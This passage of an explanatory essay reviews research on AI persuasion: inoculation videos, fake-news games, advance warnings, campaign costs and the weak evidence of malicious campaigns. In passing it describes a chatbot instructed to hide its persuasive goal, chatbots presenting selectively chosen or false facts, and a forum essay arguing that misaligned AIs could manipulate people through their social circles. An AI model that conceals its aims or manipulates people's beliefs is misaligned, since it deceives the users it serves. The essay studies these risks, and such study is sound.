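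The studies included neutral posts as well as manipulative ones, so general suspicion alone doesn't explain the improvement. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues then gave 7,286 people true and false headlines, with and without emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones.

That result partly reflects the test, because the researchers varied the truth of the headlines separately from their emotional wording, so spotting the wording gave readers little information about which headlines were true. Spotting it might be more useful where false claims are more emotional than true ones, although readers already tend to distrust emotional headlines without training. When Pennycook and colleagues combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, people did get better at telling true headlines from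 false ones, mainly because they believed more of the true ones.

Games that teach people to spot fake news have a weaker record. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of these games using signal detection methods. They found that the games made people more likely to call both true and false news false, but no better at telling the two apart.

Inoculation can also protect false beliefs. In their second *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people about the objections to their conspiracy theory that they had already heard. People who had often heard objections weren't detectably harder to persuade. But the weaker people had found those objections, the less effect the AI had, by about 3.5 points per standard deviation. Hearing weak objections may have inoculated them against strong ones. This is only a correlation, though, which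 could also arise because some people find every objection weak, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis of it was inconclusive.

The videos also cover techniques that AI persuaders may not need. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue without facts or reasoning, it used more stories and appeals to empathy. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points, about a third as much as without that instruction. Learning to spot emotional manipulation would be little use against a chatbot that mainly lists facts, some of them false or carefully chosen. Training people to resist such a chatbot would have to teach them to ask what it has left out.

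### Warnings before a conversation

In another version of the first *Just the Facts* experiment, 132 people were warned in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among the 333 people in the ordinary version. This difference could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was likely to detect only differences of 6 points or more, so it could have missed the effect of a warning that weakened persuasion by a third.

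In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, by contrast, disclosing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its effect. Participants learned that the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasive goal, which is a better reason for distrust than the goal itself. They were also discussing policies, on which people can reasonably disagree with a well-informed opponent. A warning may matter less when the AI has strong evidence against a specific factual belief.

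The warning's failure to work probably did no harm here, because the AI was arguing against conspiracy theories. If the warning had made people ignore the AI, more of them would have gone on believing false claims. Only a test that also included unsound arguments could show whether warnings help people judge AI persuasion.

### From paid experiments to ordinary life

Researchers studying AI persuasion usually pay participants to talk to an AI. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people claim. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still.

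Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI can produce arguments for almost nothing, yet using it saves only 25% to 52%, so most of the cost is probably in reaching people.

People's answers in experiments also overstate what they will do. In the election experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of that research, as saying that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes". Rand also said that after a month, about half of the persuasive effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. In a real campaign, rivals would be trying to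 win those voters back in the meantime.

The bottleneck may be wider than Simon suggests, because an AI can persuade people without a long conversation. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, a single AI message that answered the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. But participants had first written down what they believed and why, which few people do for a stranger's advert.

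The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says there is currently little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, but that this may change as the technology advances.

How reassuring it is to find no evidence of such a campaign depends on how likely researchers would be to notice one. Conversations with chatbots are mostly private, and a shift of one or two points in an election has many possible causes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.30 chance that a campaign is under way. Finding nothing should lower that to 0.04 if researchers would detect a campaign nine times out of ten, but only to 0.24 if they would detect it one time in four.

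Present experience is also weak evidence about much more capable systems. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay on an online forum, argues that a future AI could influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person, and that the person might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. It adds that the truth may not win out, since people have a poor record of changing their minds when trusted people around them believe something false. This is a prediction about systems that may never exist, and no experiment here tests it.

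Simon's argument about attention is strongest for political campaigns, which have to interrupt people who are busy with something else. It gives less reassurance about people who ask a chatbot for advice, like the poor sleeper, because they started the conversation and want to hear the answer.
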